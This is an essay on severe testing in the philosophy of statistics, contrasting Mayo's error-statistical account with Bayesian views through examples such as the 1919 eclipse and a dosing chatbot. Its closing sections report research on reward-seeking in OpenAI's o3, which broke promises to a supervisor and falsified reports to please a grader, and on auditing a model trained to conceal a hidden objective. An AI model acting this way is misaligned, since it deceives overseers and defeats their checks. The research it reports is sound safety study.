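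Mayo and Spanos call power recalculated from the actual reading "attained power". Severity equals attained power when the reading gives no signal, and one minus attained power when it does. For this reason, Glymour objects in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* to the common description of severity as attained power.

The same reading gives different severities for different claims, so Mayo thinks it is a mistake to call a test severe without saying which claim passed it and with what result. For example, an exam can be so hard that almost every student fails, including those who are ready for college. Passing it is excellent evidence that a student is ready, but failing it is poor evidence that a student is not.

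Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers twenty random questions about children's doses correctly. If its error rate on such questions were 15%, it would have made at least one mistake 96% of the time, so the claim "the error rate is below 15%" passes with a severity of 0.96. "Below 8%" passes with a severity of 0.81, and "below 1%" with only 0.18. The maker's claim that the chatbot is never wrong passes with almost no severity, since twenty answers cannot rule out very rare errors. On Mayo's account, one therefore replaces the maker's claim with a series of weaker ones and grades each.

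These numbers also depend on what the procedure was. If the engineers had taken ten batches of 100 measurements and reported only the hottest, the severity of "above 150" would drop from 0.98 to 0.79. In other cases it is less obvious which procedure to consider. The statistician David Cox described an experimenter who tosses a coin to choose between a very precise instrument and a very imprecise one. The error rate averaged over both instruments looks tolerable even if the coin has selected the imprecise one. Mayo agrees with Cox that the experimenter must use the error rate of the instrument the coin selected. This is surely right, but it means somebody has to decide which hypothetical repetitions of the test are relevant before calculating a severity.

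### When nobody can calculate the probabilities

Mayo does not think severity always needs a number. Outside formal statistics, she says, "probably" in her definition may mean only that any empirical claim could be wrong. She cites Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer who works on catastrophic failures for which nobody has a trustworthy probability model. In his version, a test is severe if it could lead to a wrong conclusion only under extraordinary circumstances.

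*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, a chapter of Mayo's 2018 book, describes a case of this sort. Biologists used to believe that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Research on kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, and on related diseases led Stanley Prusiner to suspect an infectious protein. His preparations contained protein but no nucleic acid, and at first he thought he had made a mistake. But the result persisted, and researchers eventually demonstrated it by transmitting disease to animals. Mayo considers the old belief refuted, even though it remains logically possible that nucleic acid plays some hidden part and nobody calculated an error probability for the whole investigation.

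Judgements like this can be well founded, and people can often rank tests without a probability model. An exam covering the last two years of high school is a harder test of readiness for college than one covering sixth-grade work. But without a model, a severity of 0.84 has no meaning, and two people who disagree about whether some circumstance is "extraordinary" cannot settle it by calculation. Mayo's account lets them argue more specifically about which errors the procedure would have caught.

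### From small claims to theories

Claims about an average temperature are a long way from theories of gravitation. Mayo gets from one to the other by dividing a large question into smaller ones. In the case of the 1919 eclipse, she separates three questions:

- Did starlight passing the sun bend by the amount Einstein predicted, rather than the amount derived from Newton?
- If so, did the sun's gravity bend it in the way Einstein described?
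- Is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, correct as a whole?

The first of these is a statistical question much like the one about the water. The predicted deflection was 0.87 seconds of arc under Newton's theory and 1.75 under Einstein's. The expedition to Sobral in Brazil measured 1.98, with a standard error of 0.18, and the one to the island of Principe measured 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the claim that the deflection exceeded 0.87 passes with a severity of about 0.95 on the Principe result alone, and nearly 1 on the Sobral result.

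The second question needed other evidence. Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition, worried that the apparatus itself might have shifted the images, so the astronomers photographed a different field of stars at the same altitude. Those images showed no appreciable shift, which made a fault in the apparatus an unlikely explanation. This did not establish all of general relativity, and Mayo does not claim that it did.

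Mayo thinks that if the photographs had shown no deflection, astronomers would have blamed their instruments, and rightly so, because the equipment of 1919 could easily have missed such a small effect. Here too she disagrees with Popper's admirers, who praise Einstein for staking his theory on the outcome. The psychologist Paul Meehl considered it cheating to count a success in a theory's favour without counting a failure against it. Mayo answers that a test may hardly ever pass a false claim and still often fail a true one, in which case only a pass is informative.

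### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher John Earman doubted that this method could be applied to high-level theories. Saying that a theory would probably have failed the test if it were false seems to require knowing the probability of the result under every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet. Mayo replies that "the claim is false" refers to a specific error within one experiment. If the claim is that the water is above 150 degrees, the only alternative is that it is at 150 or below.

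Mayo's approach works for small claims, but she accepts that it doesn't let her call a large theory severely tested while parts of it remain untested. Other philosophers, including Alan Chalmers and Larry Laudan, suggested that she count a theory as severely tested if it has survived tests that its known rivals failed. She refuses because she would then face the same problem as Popper, that a theory can be the "best-tested" one even though nobody has tested it well.

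John Roberts, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, objects in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that, by Mayo's definition, none of the tests that Newton's theory of gravitation passed was even slightly severe. General relativity predicts the same results to within the accuracy of the measurements, so Newton's theory would have passed all those tests even if it were false and relativity were true. It makes no difference that nobody had thought of relativity at the time.

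Roberts also gives a way to raise the same difficulty against any general theory. Scientists have tested the theory only in some region of space and time, so a rival theory could add a field that is too weak to notice in that region but has large effects elsewhere. The rival would fit all the results observed so far, yet it would be more than a rewording of the original theory because it makes different predictions elsewhere.

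Mayo can answer that the old tests did show that the planets move as Newton's theory predicts, to within a certain margin. Relativity predicts the same motions to within that margin, so the finding survived the change of theory. She regards this stability as an advantage over comparative accounts, in which a theory may lose its standing as soon as someone invents a good rival. This is a strong reply about knowledge of the planets, but it means accepting that two centuries of success did not severely test the claim that Newton's law holds everywhere.

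Roberts doubts that even the smaller claims were severely tested. The astronomers could test severely whether certain stars appeared in different places on two sets of photographs. To conclude that the light bent near the sun, they also had to assume that nothing else along its path, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens, had bent it. A severe test of that assumption would have to exclude every other possible cause of bending at every point between the earth and the stars.

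His solution is to make severity relative to stated assumptions. To keep people from choosing convenient assumptions, he favours those that let scientists measure the same quantity in several independent ways, since the measurements might then disagree and reveal a mistake. This seems a reasonable description of what physicists do, but it brings back something like Popper's background knowledge, so two groups could assess the same test differently.

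Soshichi Uchii, a philosopher at Kyoto University, raises a related problem that doesn't involve grand theories. In an example from *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, someone picks one of five coins at random. The coins' chances of landing heads are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The claim is that the chosen coin is the fair one, and a single toss gives heads. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and so do the other four on average. The result is therefore equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and Uchii concludes that it tests the claim and its denial equally severely.

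He is wrong to think the same would be true of any other result. Two heads in a row have a probability of 25% with the fair coin and about 41% on average with the others. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses have a probability of about 8% with the fair coin and less than one in 40 million with the others. The single toss is a weak test of both claims.

Mayo requires severity to be high against each alternative separately, not just on average, and one toss that lands heads cannot rule out a coin that always lands heads. Uchii responds that this requirement changes her original definition and obliges her to know all the alternatives in advance.

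The first point is fair, but the second goes too far. Nobody has to list every temperature below 150, because each would make a reading of 152 even less probable than 150 does. Uchii's own historical case, Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, includes a similar argument. Perrin wanted to know whether something outside the liquid was causing the jittery movement of tiny particles suspended in it. On Mayo's reading, he did not need a list of outside causes, because any of them would be expected to push neighbouring particles in roughly the same direction, and neighbouring particles moved independently. This argument requires knowing what the alternatives would have in common, and it would fail if some unknown outside cause pushed each particle separately. It therefore reduces the problem of unconceived alternatives but does not remove it.

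### Theories built of many tested parts

In a review of Mayo's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Prasanta Bandyopadhyay doubts that scientists could combine severe tests of a theory's parts into a severe test of the whole, even if they could test every part severely. He appeals to the rule of probability that a combination of claims cannot be more probable than any one of them, and is usually less probable. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

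Mayo calls this effect "drag-down" and contrasts it with "lift-off", in which a conclusion is more reliable than any single piece of evidence for it. Her three scales illustrate lift-off because each could be wrong, but their readings can be checked against one another. Bandyopadhyay objects that she does not say when lift-off should outweigh drag-down. Mayo does distinguish arguments that collapse if one step fails from arguments in which separate lines of evidence converge. But telling them apart requires judging whether the separate lines could all share the same mistake, and she offers no general rule for that.

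The rule about combined claims does less damage to severity than it first appears to. Suppose each of ten tests would expose a fault in its own claim 95% of the time. If any of the ten claims is false, its test will catch it 95% of the time, so the theory as a whole will fail at least that often. But if each test also fails a true claim 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, a completely true theory will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. For a theory like Newton's, the greater difficulty is the one Roberts describes, that it includes claims about places where nobody has tested it.

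### What happens as samples grow

In 2026 Glymour raised a mathematical objection that applies even to the water temperature. Statisticians usually want a method's chance of making a mistake to approach zero as the data accumulate. Suppose the true average is exactly 151, so the claim that it is above 151 is false. Glymour shows that the severity of this claim is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however many measurements the engineers make. The observed average moves closer to 151 as the sample grows, but the range of averages they would expect narrows at the same rate. If they accept any claim with a severity of at least 0.95, they will accept this false one 5% of the time at any sample size.

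Glymour concludes that the engineers must raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows. His calculation is correct, but it applies when the true value lies exactly at the boundary of the claim, so the false claim that keeps passing misses the truth by the smallest possible margin. If the true average is 150.9, the engineers accept "above 151" about 4% of the time with 100 measurements, 0.4% of the time with 10,000, and practically never with a million.

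Raising the threshold also means that true claims reach it less often. If the true average is 151.2 and the engineers take 10,000 measurements, "above 151" reaches a severity of 0.95 about 64% of the time, but 0.999 only about 14% of the time. Mayo and Spanos avoid a single threshold by recommending that investigators report the severity of several claims. The engineers would then publish a list like the one in the table, but the regulator would still have to decide how much severity to require before shutting down the plant.

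## The Bayesian view: a severe test can yield strong evidence

The regulator would probably also like to know how probable it is that the water is too hot. Mayo's figures cannot answer that, because she assigns no probabilities to claims. Bayesians do. They begin with a prior probability, which is how probable they consider a claim before the test, and the result turns it into a posterior probability. For a claim and one rival, Bayes' theorem takes a simple form:

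posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The result can change the odds only through the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose it will rain on exactly one day of a 30-day month, and the rival hypothesis is that the rain is equally likely to fall on any day. One forecaster's theory implies that it will fall in the first fifteen days, with each of those days equally likely. Another's implies that it will fall on the 12th. We compare each theory separately with the rival, giving the theory a prior probability of 10% and the rival 90%. It then rains on the 12th.

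| Prediction | Likelihood of the theory | Likelihood of the rival | Bayes factor | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifteen days | 1/15 | 1/30 | 2 | 18% |
| The 12th | 1 | 1/30 | 30 | 77% |

Rain on the 13th would have refuted the precise theory but not the vague one, so the precise forecaster took a bigger risk. If the rival is true, the vague prediction succeeds half the time and the precise one succeeds one time in thirty. Each Bayes factor in the table is 1 divided by that chance of a false pass. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, concludes that Popper was right to value risky predictions but wrong to refuse to assign probabilities to theories, since Bayes' theorem explains why the success of a riskier prediction is stronger evidence.

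The Bayes factor also avoids a problem with Popper's formulas, which gave the children's test a lower severity for a pharmacist who already trusted the chatbot than for a sceptical colleague. The Bayes factor uses the probability of the result under the rival alone, so both pharmacists get 5.3 to 1. They still end up with different beliefs if they start with different ones. If their prior probabilities for "never wrong" were 90% and 10%, twenty correct answers would raise them to 98% and 37%.

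### Severity as a choice of hypotheses

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) give the fullest Bayesian account of severity in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They say that Bayesians should care about severity, and they ask how Bayesians can account for its value. They reject the view that severity fits more naturally into statistics based on error rates.

Many Bayesians would also say no to the first question. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihoods contain all the evidence a result provides about a set of hypotheses. Bayes' theorem has no term for how hard the experimenter tried to refute the claim, or for results that could have occurred but did not. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that the Bayes factor for a given result is the same whether or not the test was severe. They place severity in the design of the experiment and the choice of hypotheses.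 They call a test severe if the hypothesis makes specific predictions, ruling out a large share of the possible results, and its competitor predicts something clearly different.

Their worked example is a fictional trial for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some receive psychotherapy (treatment A) and others the same psychotherapy with the drug MDMA (treatment B). A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of A below 50% and that of B above 50%. A specific one puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. Both are compared with an "encompassing" hypothesis, under which all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally probable for each treatment. The table gives the Bayes factors when a quarter of the patients recover under A and three quarters under B, a result that fits both the vague and the specific hypothesis perfectly.

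| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor | Expected evidence before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 20 | 16.53 | 6.32 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.37 | 1.61 |
| Vague | 4 | 2.64 | 1.25 |

The specific hypothesis gains more from four patients per treatment than the vague one gains from twenty. This is because each Bayes factor equals the share of probability within the hypothesis's ranges after the trial, divided by the share there before. The vague hypothesis started with 25%, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4, while the specific one started with 1% and could reach 100. The specific hypothesis can also lose more support. If half the patients recovered in both groups of twenty, the Bayes factor would be exactly 1 for the vague hypothesis but about 15 to 1 against the specific one.

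On the conventional scale, which goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 10 and 30 is strong evidence. But the probability that the success rates lie within the specific hypothesis's ranges has risen from 1% to about 17%, so at least one of them probably lies outside. The probability of the vague hypothesis has risen from 25% to 97%. A Bayesian can correctly reply that evidence is a change in probability, not a level, as Popper argued with his die, but that does not make the test of the specific hypothesis severe. Five recoveries out of twenty are only 1.6 times as probable with a success rate of 25% as with one of 35%, so the trial could easily have missed an error of that size. Mayo made the same objection with the white swan.

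Van Dongen and colleagues complain in turn that Mayo's severity does not depend on what is normal. In their variation of her example, the water is normally at 100 degrees instead of 150. After a reading of 152, the severity for the claim that the water is above 153, the emergency level, would still be 0.16, yet the engineers obviously ought to act. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that exaggerated claims are too easy to support when they are compared with something as remote as 100 degrees.

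Her argument is the stronger one here. The reading favours 153 over 100 by an enormous factor, but it does not favour 153 over 151, since it is one degree from each. The engineers may well be right to act because an emergency would be so harmful, even though they lack good evidence that one has begun.

### Evidence expected and evidence obtained

The last column of the table is how van Dongen and colleagues put a number on the value of a severe test. Before the trial, they take every possible result y, work out the Bayes factor it would produce, and average the logarithms, ignoring their signs:

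expected evidence = Σ p(y) × |log BF(y)|

Here p(y) is the probability of the result, averaged over the two competing hypotheses. Ignoring the sign means 10-to-1 evidence against the hypothesis counts as much as 10-to-1 evidence for it. A test scores zero if both hypotheses make the same predictions. The specific hypothesis scores highest partly because it would so often be proved wrong.

This measure breaks down for the chatbot. The claim "never wrong" gives any mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake produces an infinite logarithm. The average is then infinite too, however small the chance of seeing a mistake, so the adult questions score the same as the children's. Van Dongen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the psychologist Jonathan Nelson had objected to these infinities. We can avoid them by weakening the claim to "wrong once in 10,000 answers". If we give this claim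 and the faulty chatbot equal prior probabilities, and record only whether any mistake occurred, the children's test scores 3.4 and the adult test 0.11, using natural logarithms. The order is sensible again, but the scores depend on our choice of one in 10,000.

An experimenter can also calculate in advance how often a design will produce misleading evidence. In an example from van Dongen and colleagues, two groups of 36 people are compared to find out whether a treatment has a moderate effect or none, and a Bayes factor of 3 counts as evidence either way. If the effect is real, the experiment will produce evidence for "no effect" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, the rate of misleading evidence falls to 0.2%. Van Dongen and colleagues therefore propose that we have evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor is high enough and the design had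 a low probability of misleading evidence.

A test can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose the pharmacist asks the twenty adult questions and the chatbot gets one wrong. This was a weak test, with only a 4% chance of exposing the fault, but the mistake refutes "never wrong" as completely as a mistake about a child's dose would. Expected evidence is a reason to choose one test over another before running it. Once the result is known, a Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle no longer needs the expected evidence. Mayo points out that van Dongen and colleagues cannot accept the principle and also make their second condition a requirement for having evidence. Mayo's dispute with them over stopping rules and selected results starts from this objection.

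Bayesians do have some protection against being misled. If the rival is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of c or more in favour of the claim is at most 1/c. This is because every result that gives such a Bayes factor is at least c times as probable under the claim as under the rival, and the probabilities under the claim cannot add up to more than 1. The children's test reaches this limit exactly, since the chance of a Bayes factor of 5.3 with the faulty chatbot is 19%, or 1/5.3.

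Mayo objects that this guarantee holds only if one of two exact hypotheses, both stated in advance, is true. If the chatbot gets 4% of children's doses wrong rather than 8%, it will answer all twenty questions correctly 44% of the time. The pharmacist will then report a Bayes factor of 5.3 for "never wrong" more than twice as often as the limit allows.

### What a Bayesian has to supply

Calculating a Bayes factor requires a probability for the result under each hypothesis. "Exactly 150 degrees" provides one, but for "above 150 degrees" somebody must first decide how probable each higher temperature is. Suppose the engineers compare these two hypotheses after an average reading of 152. If they spread the probability evenly from 150 to 154, the Bayes factor favours "above 150" by 4.4 to 1. If they spread it evenly from 150 to 190, the same reading favours "exactly 150" by 2.2 to 1, because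 a reading of 152 would be practically impossible at most of the temperatures in that range.

Van Dongen and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a virtue because it makes scientists work out what their theories predict before they see the data. The engineers' prediction in the second case was very vague, and a vague prediction should receive less support. But this defence works only if the range is based on a theory. If the engineers chose 190 only to be on the safe side, their caution reversed the conclusion.

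It is harder still to work out how probable a result is if the claim is false, because this covers every way the claim could be false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises the same difficulty for Mayo's definition, which also uses this probability and gives no general method for calculating it. In simple cases Mayo can use the least favourable value, such as 150 degrees. A Bayesian has to average over all the values and so needs a weight for each.

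Prior probabilities for the hypotheses themselves do not affect the Bayes factor, but they help determine whether the evidence is sufficient. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) uses them to set a threshold for something like severity, the ratio of a test's power to its false-positive rate, for tests that report only "significant" or "not significant". At the common values of 80% and 5%, a significant result is 16 times as probable if the effect exists as it is if there is none. Suppose a field wants 95% of its significant findings to be true, and one in ten of the hypotheses it tests is true. A significant result must then raise the odds that a hypothesis is true from 1:9 to 19:1, which requires a ratio of 171.

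Pollanen calls this standard only "severity-like", because the ratio leaves out which specific error the test was meant to detect. It also leaves out how far a result went beyond the cut-off. The required ratio falls as the tested hypotheses become more plausible. The ratio of 16 is sufficient in a field where more than about 54% of the tested hypotheses are true, so the same test can count as severe among cautious researchers but not among bold ones, which Popper would have considered backwards.

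### When the truth is not on the list

Roberts objected that, by Mayo's definition, Newton's theory had never faced a severe test, because relativity would have produced the same results. A Bayesian seems to avoid this objection, because they can say that the evidence favoured Newton's theory over the rivals people had thought of without claiming that it had been tested against every possible rival. When Einstein proposed a new rival, astronomers could compare the two theories.

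This approach works as long as the Bayesian only compares the listed hypotheses. It fails when the Bayesian turns those comparisons into a probability that the theory is true, because the probabilities of the listed hypotheses have to add up to 1, which leaves nothing for hypotheses that aren't on the list. Suppose the pharmacist considers only "never wrong" and "wrong about 8% of children's doses", but the chatbot's actual fault concerns patients with failing kidneys. A hundred correct answers about children with healthy kidneys would favour "never wrong" by more than 4,000 to 1. If the pharmacist initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, he or she would become almost certain that the chatbot is never wrong, which is false.

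The obvious remedy is to add "something else is wrong" to the list. Suppose it gets a prior probability of 10%, and the other two hypotheses get 45% each. The pharmacist must then estimate how probable a hundred correct answers are if something else is wrong. If a hundred correct answers are certain in that case, the probability of "never wrong" rises to 82%. If they have a probability of 1%, it rises to 99.8%. The result depends on a guess about faults that nobody has described. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that adding such a catch-all can change the other probabilities substantially. They add that if the truth is missing from the list, more data will generally shift probability towards the listed hypotheses that best predict the data, and these may still be badly wrong about what the scientist wants to know.

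So the Bayesian view mostly moves the problem of unconceived alternatives rather than solving it. Mayo faces the problem when she wants to say a large theory has passed a severe test, and Bayesians face it when they list the alternatives. Their list can also affect which experiments they do. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, twelve rounds to discover the equation behind a simulated system. In each round they could propose equations and choose two new conditions to measure. The true curve had a narrow peak covering 7% of the range of one variable, and the starting data missed it. Smooth equations therefore fitted those data well and agreed with one another in the gap that contained the peak.

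GPT-6.1-Sol tended to measure where its best equations disagreed most, which is the usual advice for telling rival equations apart. It measured in the region of the peak in only 1 of 32 trials and never found the right equation. Sonnet 5.5, which followed the disagreements less closely, reached the region in 19 trials and found the right equation in 7. Random choices would have reached it 82% of the time, and simply measuring in the middle of the widest gap reached it every time. Before reaching the peak, GPT-6.1-Sol was typically trying to distinguish equations that differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

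Cang built the system to contain this trap, so the experiment does not show how often scientists will encounter one. The models did not calculate expected Bayes factors, but doing so would not have helped them. Where all the rival hypotheses on a list make the same prediction, every result has a Bayes factor of 1, so the expected evidence from testing there is zero.

### Fitting a model and then trying to break it

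Gelman and Shalizi take a position between Mayo and most Bayesians. They are statisticians who work largely with social science data, where they assume that every model is false, so they see little point in calculating the probability that a model is true. They use Bayes' theorem to estimate the quantities in a model, and then look for ways the fitted model fails.

Their usual method is the posterior predictive check. They use the fitted model to generate many simulated data sets of the same size as the real one, and compare them with the real data, preferably on a graph. If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulated ones, something in the model is wrong. If the real data look typical, that supports the model only to the extent that the check would probably have shown a problem had the model been false. Gelman and Shalizi adopt this condition from Mayo's idea of severity. They treat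 the prior probabilities as another assumption to check, not as anyone's personal beliefs.

One of their examples concerns income and voting in the United States. Their first model assumed that richer people were more likely to vote Republican, and that income made the same difference in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that the second assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another study, Gelman and a colleague began with the standard assumption that redrawing electoral districts shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that the shift was not constant, and a better model showed that redistricting mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

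In both cases the researchers rejected a model before they had a replacement. A Bayes factor does not allow this, because it requires a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi think it is normal in science to reject a model without having a replacement. Physicists knew by about 1900 that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble, though they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics. King likewise recommends that automated scientists use checks that don't require a rival model, arguing that their lists of models will never be complete.

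The checks also avoid the problem with the range of temperatures. The engineers estimate that the water is about 152 degrees whether they allow for temperatures up to 154 or up to 190, even though this choice changes which hypothesis the Bayes factor favors. Gelman and Shalizi give this as a reason to distrust Bayes factors between models, since an assumption that hardly affects the estimates can decide the comparison.

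But how well a posterior predictive check works depends on which feature of the data someone chooses to examine, and some statisticians think these checks too seldom detect a bad model. They also can't reveal a misfit where there are no data. The smooth curves in Cang's experiment could have passed every check against the measurements GPT-6.1-Sol had taken, because it had rarely measured anything near the peak.

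## Whether the ingenuity of a test can be measured

In Cang's experiment, measuring near the peak would have been an excellent test, but nothing in the equations on GPT-6.1-Sol's list indicated this. To recognize it, the model needed some reason to suspect that the true equation was missing from the list.

Accounts of severity differ on how much of a test's ingenuity a score can capture. Bayesians can score a test by its expected evidence once they have a list of hypotheses. Mayo can score it by how often it would reveal a particular error. Popper thought that no formula could fully capture ingenuity, so judging it is left to people who know where a claim is likely to fail. Both scores are useful, but neither can be calculated until somebody has named a rival hypothesis or an error, which is often the part that takes ingenuity.

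### Why an arrangement is hard to score

Nobody can list all the ways to test a claim. The pharmacist could ask the chatbot about adults, children or patients with failing kidneys. A colleague might suggest giving a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or misspelling one drug's name so that it resembles another's. Nobody knows how many more such ideas there are, so we can use the 81% chance that questions about children would expose the fault to rank that test only against tests somebody has already thought of.

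Ingenuity also depends on what people know at the time, and a clever test looks routine once others have copied it. If every hospital asked chatbots about children's doses, the questions would no longer seem ingenious, but they would still expose the same fault as often as before. By Popper's formulas, the copied test becomes less severe with repeated passes. On Mayo's account, it stays as severe as it was unless makers start preparing their chatbots for it. Mayo's account seems more useful to a hospital, which needs to know whether the test would catch a bad chatbot.

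Another difficulty is that the best test of a claim may come from an opponent, after its supporters have scored their own tests. Popper wrote in his 1959 preface that we should try as hard as we can to overthrow our own solutions, that few of us do, and that other people fortunately supply the criticism.

### Making two hypotheses disagree

An ingenious test often uses a case where the claim and its best rival predict different results. Philosophers call such a test a crucial experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but that learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a thousand more successes cannot distinguish a program that seeks the coin from one that runs right, but a single game with the coin moved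 elsewhere can.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, needed a test for language models equivalent to moving the coin. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

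The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, because the copies might have imitated the behaviour described. Teaching the beliefs through training, instead of stating them in the prompt, also made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

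Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts and how often an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training, broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
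|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the model follows the grader | More broken promises | Fewer |
| Prediction if the model follows the leadership | Fewer | More |
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour shifted by 78 percentage points towards the grader's supposed wishes and away from the leadership's. For the early version, the difference was 16 points. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports.

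The late version may simply have absorbed the documents better. To examine this, Højmark and colleagues also taught the models about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set various parties against each other, including users and an invented EU law. Over 14 coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew during training, while the differences between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that gave users and leadership equal weight would show no difference between them however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations separately and found none adequate, though all the evidence about training comes from one run.

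The researchers' first test failed because they taught each model about one party's wishes at a time, and the models extended those wishes to other parties. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The hypotheses predicted different results only when two parties wanted opposite things. The researchers discovered this by reading the models' reasoning after the first test failed, and it is hard to see how they could have used a formula to predict it.

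A small difference would have been much harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found nothing in a new model, the model might not be a reward-seeker, or the documents might not have changed its beliefs enough.

They therefore tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers blamed the model rather than the method, with some independent support, since other checks had shown that this model had learned its preference least well. But the method is harder to refute if testers may decide afterwards that a planted preference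 was too weak.

### Counting planted faults

Planting faults is the best attempt so far at measuring how well a test is arranged. Radar systems used to put artificial aircraft on operators' screens, both to keep the operators alert and to measure their performance. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg proposed planting bugs for programmers to find, and Harlan Mills of IBM soon turned the idea into a way to estimate how many bugs remain.

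Suppose the chatbot takes its doses from a large table. A colleague secretly changes 20 entries, and the pharmacist then checks the table by whatever method is under examination. The pharmacist finds 15 of the planted errors and 6 real ones. Since the method found three quarters of the planted errors, the 6 real ones are presumably about three quarters of all the real errors:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × planted / planted found = 6 × 20/15 = 8

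So about two real errors remain. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives this formula and compares it to a problem about marked fish. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing marked ones and seeing what share of a later catch is marked, a method called capture and recapture. The US National Academies also treat seeding software with faults as the same method.

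Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. With 15 of the 20 found, the method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of real errors between about 7 and 12. The luck involved in finding the real errors adds further uncertainty.

The estimate also depends on planted and real errors being equally easy to find. If the real ones were only half as easy to find, the pharmacist would have found 37.5% of them, so there would be 16 in total and 10 still in the table. Planting more errors would narrow the statistical margin but would not reveal that the real ones were harder to find.

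Under the same assumption, planted faults can yield a severity in Mayo's sense. Suppose the pharmacist searches until all 20 planted errors have turned up, and finds no real ones. A single real error would be equally likely to turn up at any point among the 21, so the pharmacist would miss it only if it came last. The claim that there are no real errors therefore has a severity of 20/21, or 95%. More generally, with S planted errors, the claim that there are at most k real ones has severity S/(S + k + 1), provided the search has found no more than k. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* gives this expression as a measure of confidence.

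Testers can make a similar estimate without planting defects by comparing two independent sets of reports. In an example from McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, the two sets contain 400 and 350 defects, with 150 in both, so the estimated total is 400 × 350/150, or about 933. Seeding the same imaginary program gives a similar figure, 967, because testers found 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 real ones. Both estimates could still be too low. If some real defects are very hard to find, both sets of reports will miss them, and so will testers who do well on easy planted ones.

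Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption directly in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They ran eight fuzzers (programs that feed software vast numbers of inputs to try to make it crash) on 20 targets containing planted bugs, using more than 80 years of computer time. Some of the targets also contained real bugs, 50 in all, that others had already documented, and the fuzzers found none of these.

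For one target, the network program tcpdump, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs and no real ones. With a success rate of 78% and no real bugs found, the seeding formula gives an estimate of zero real bugs, but there were at least 28. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the fuzzers missed these because they were farther from the path that the program follows with ordinary inputs, while the planted bugs were mostly close to it. Newer planting methods produced bugs that were harder to find, but still easier than real ones.

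### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues turned the same idea into a contest for people who audit AI models. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the teams cannot repeat the contest once they know the objective.

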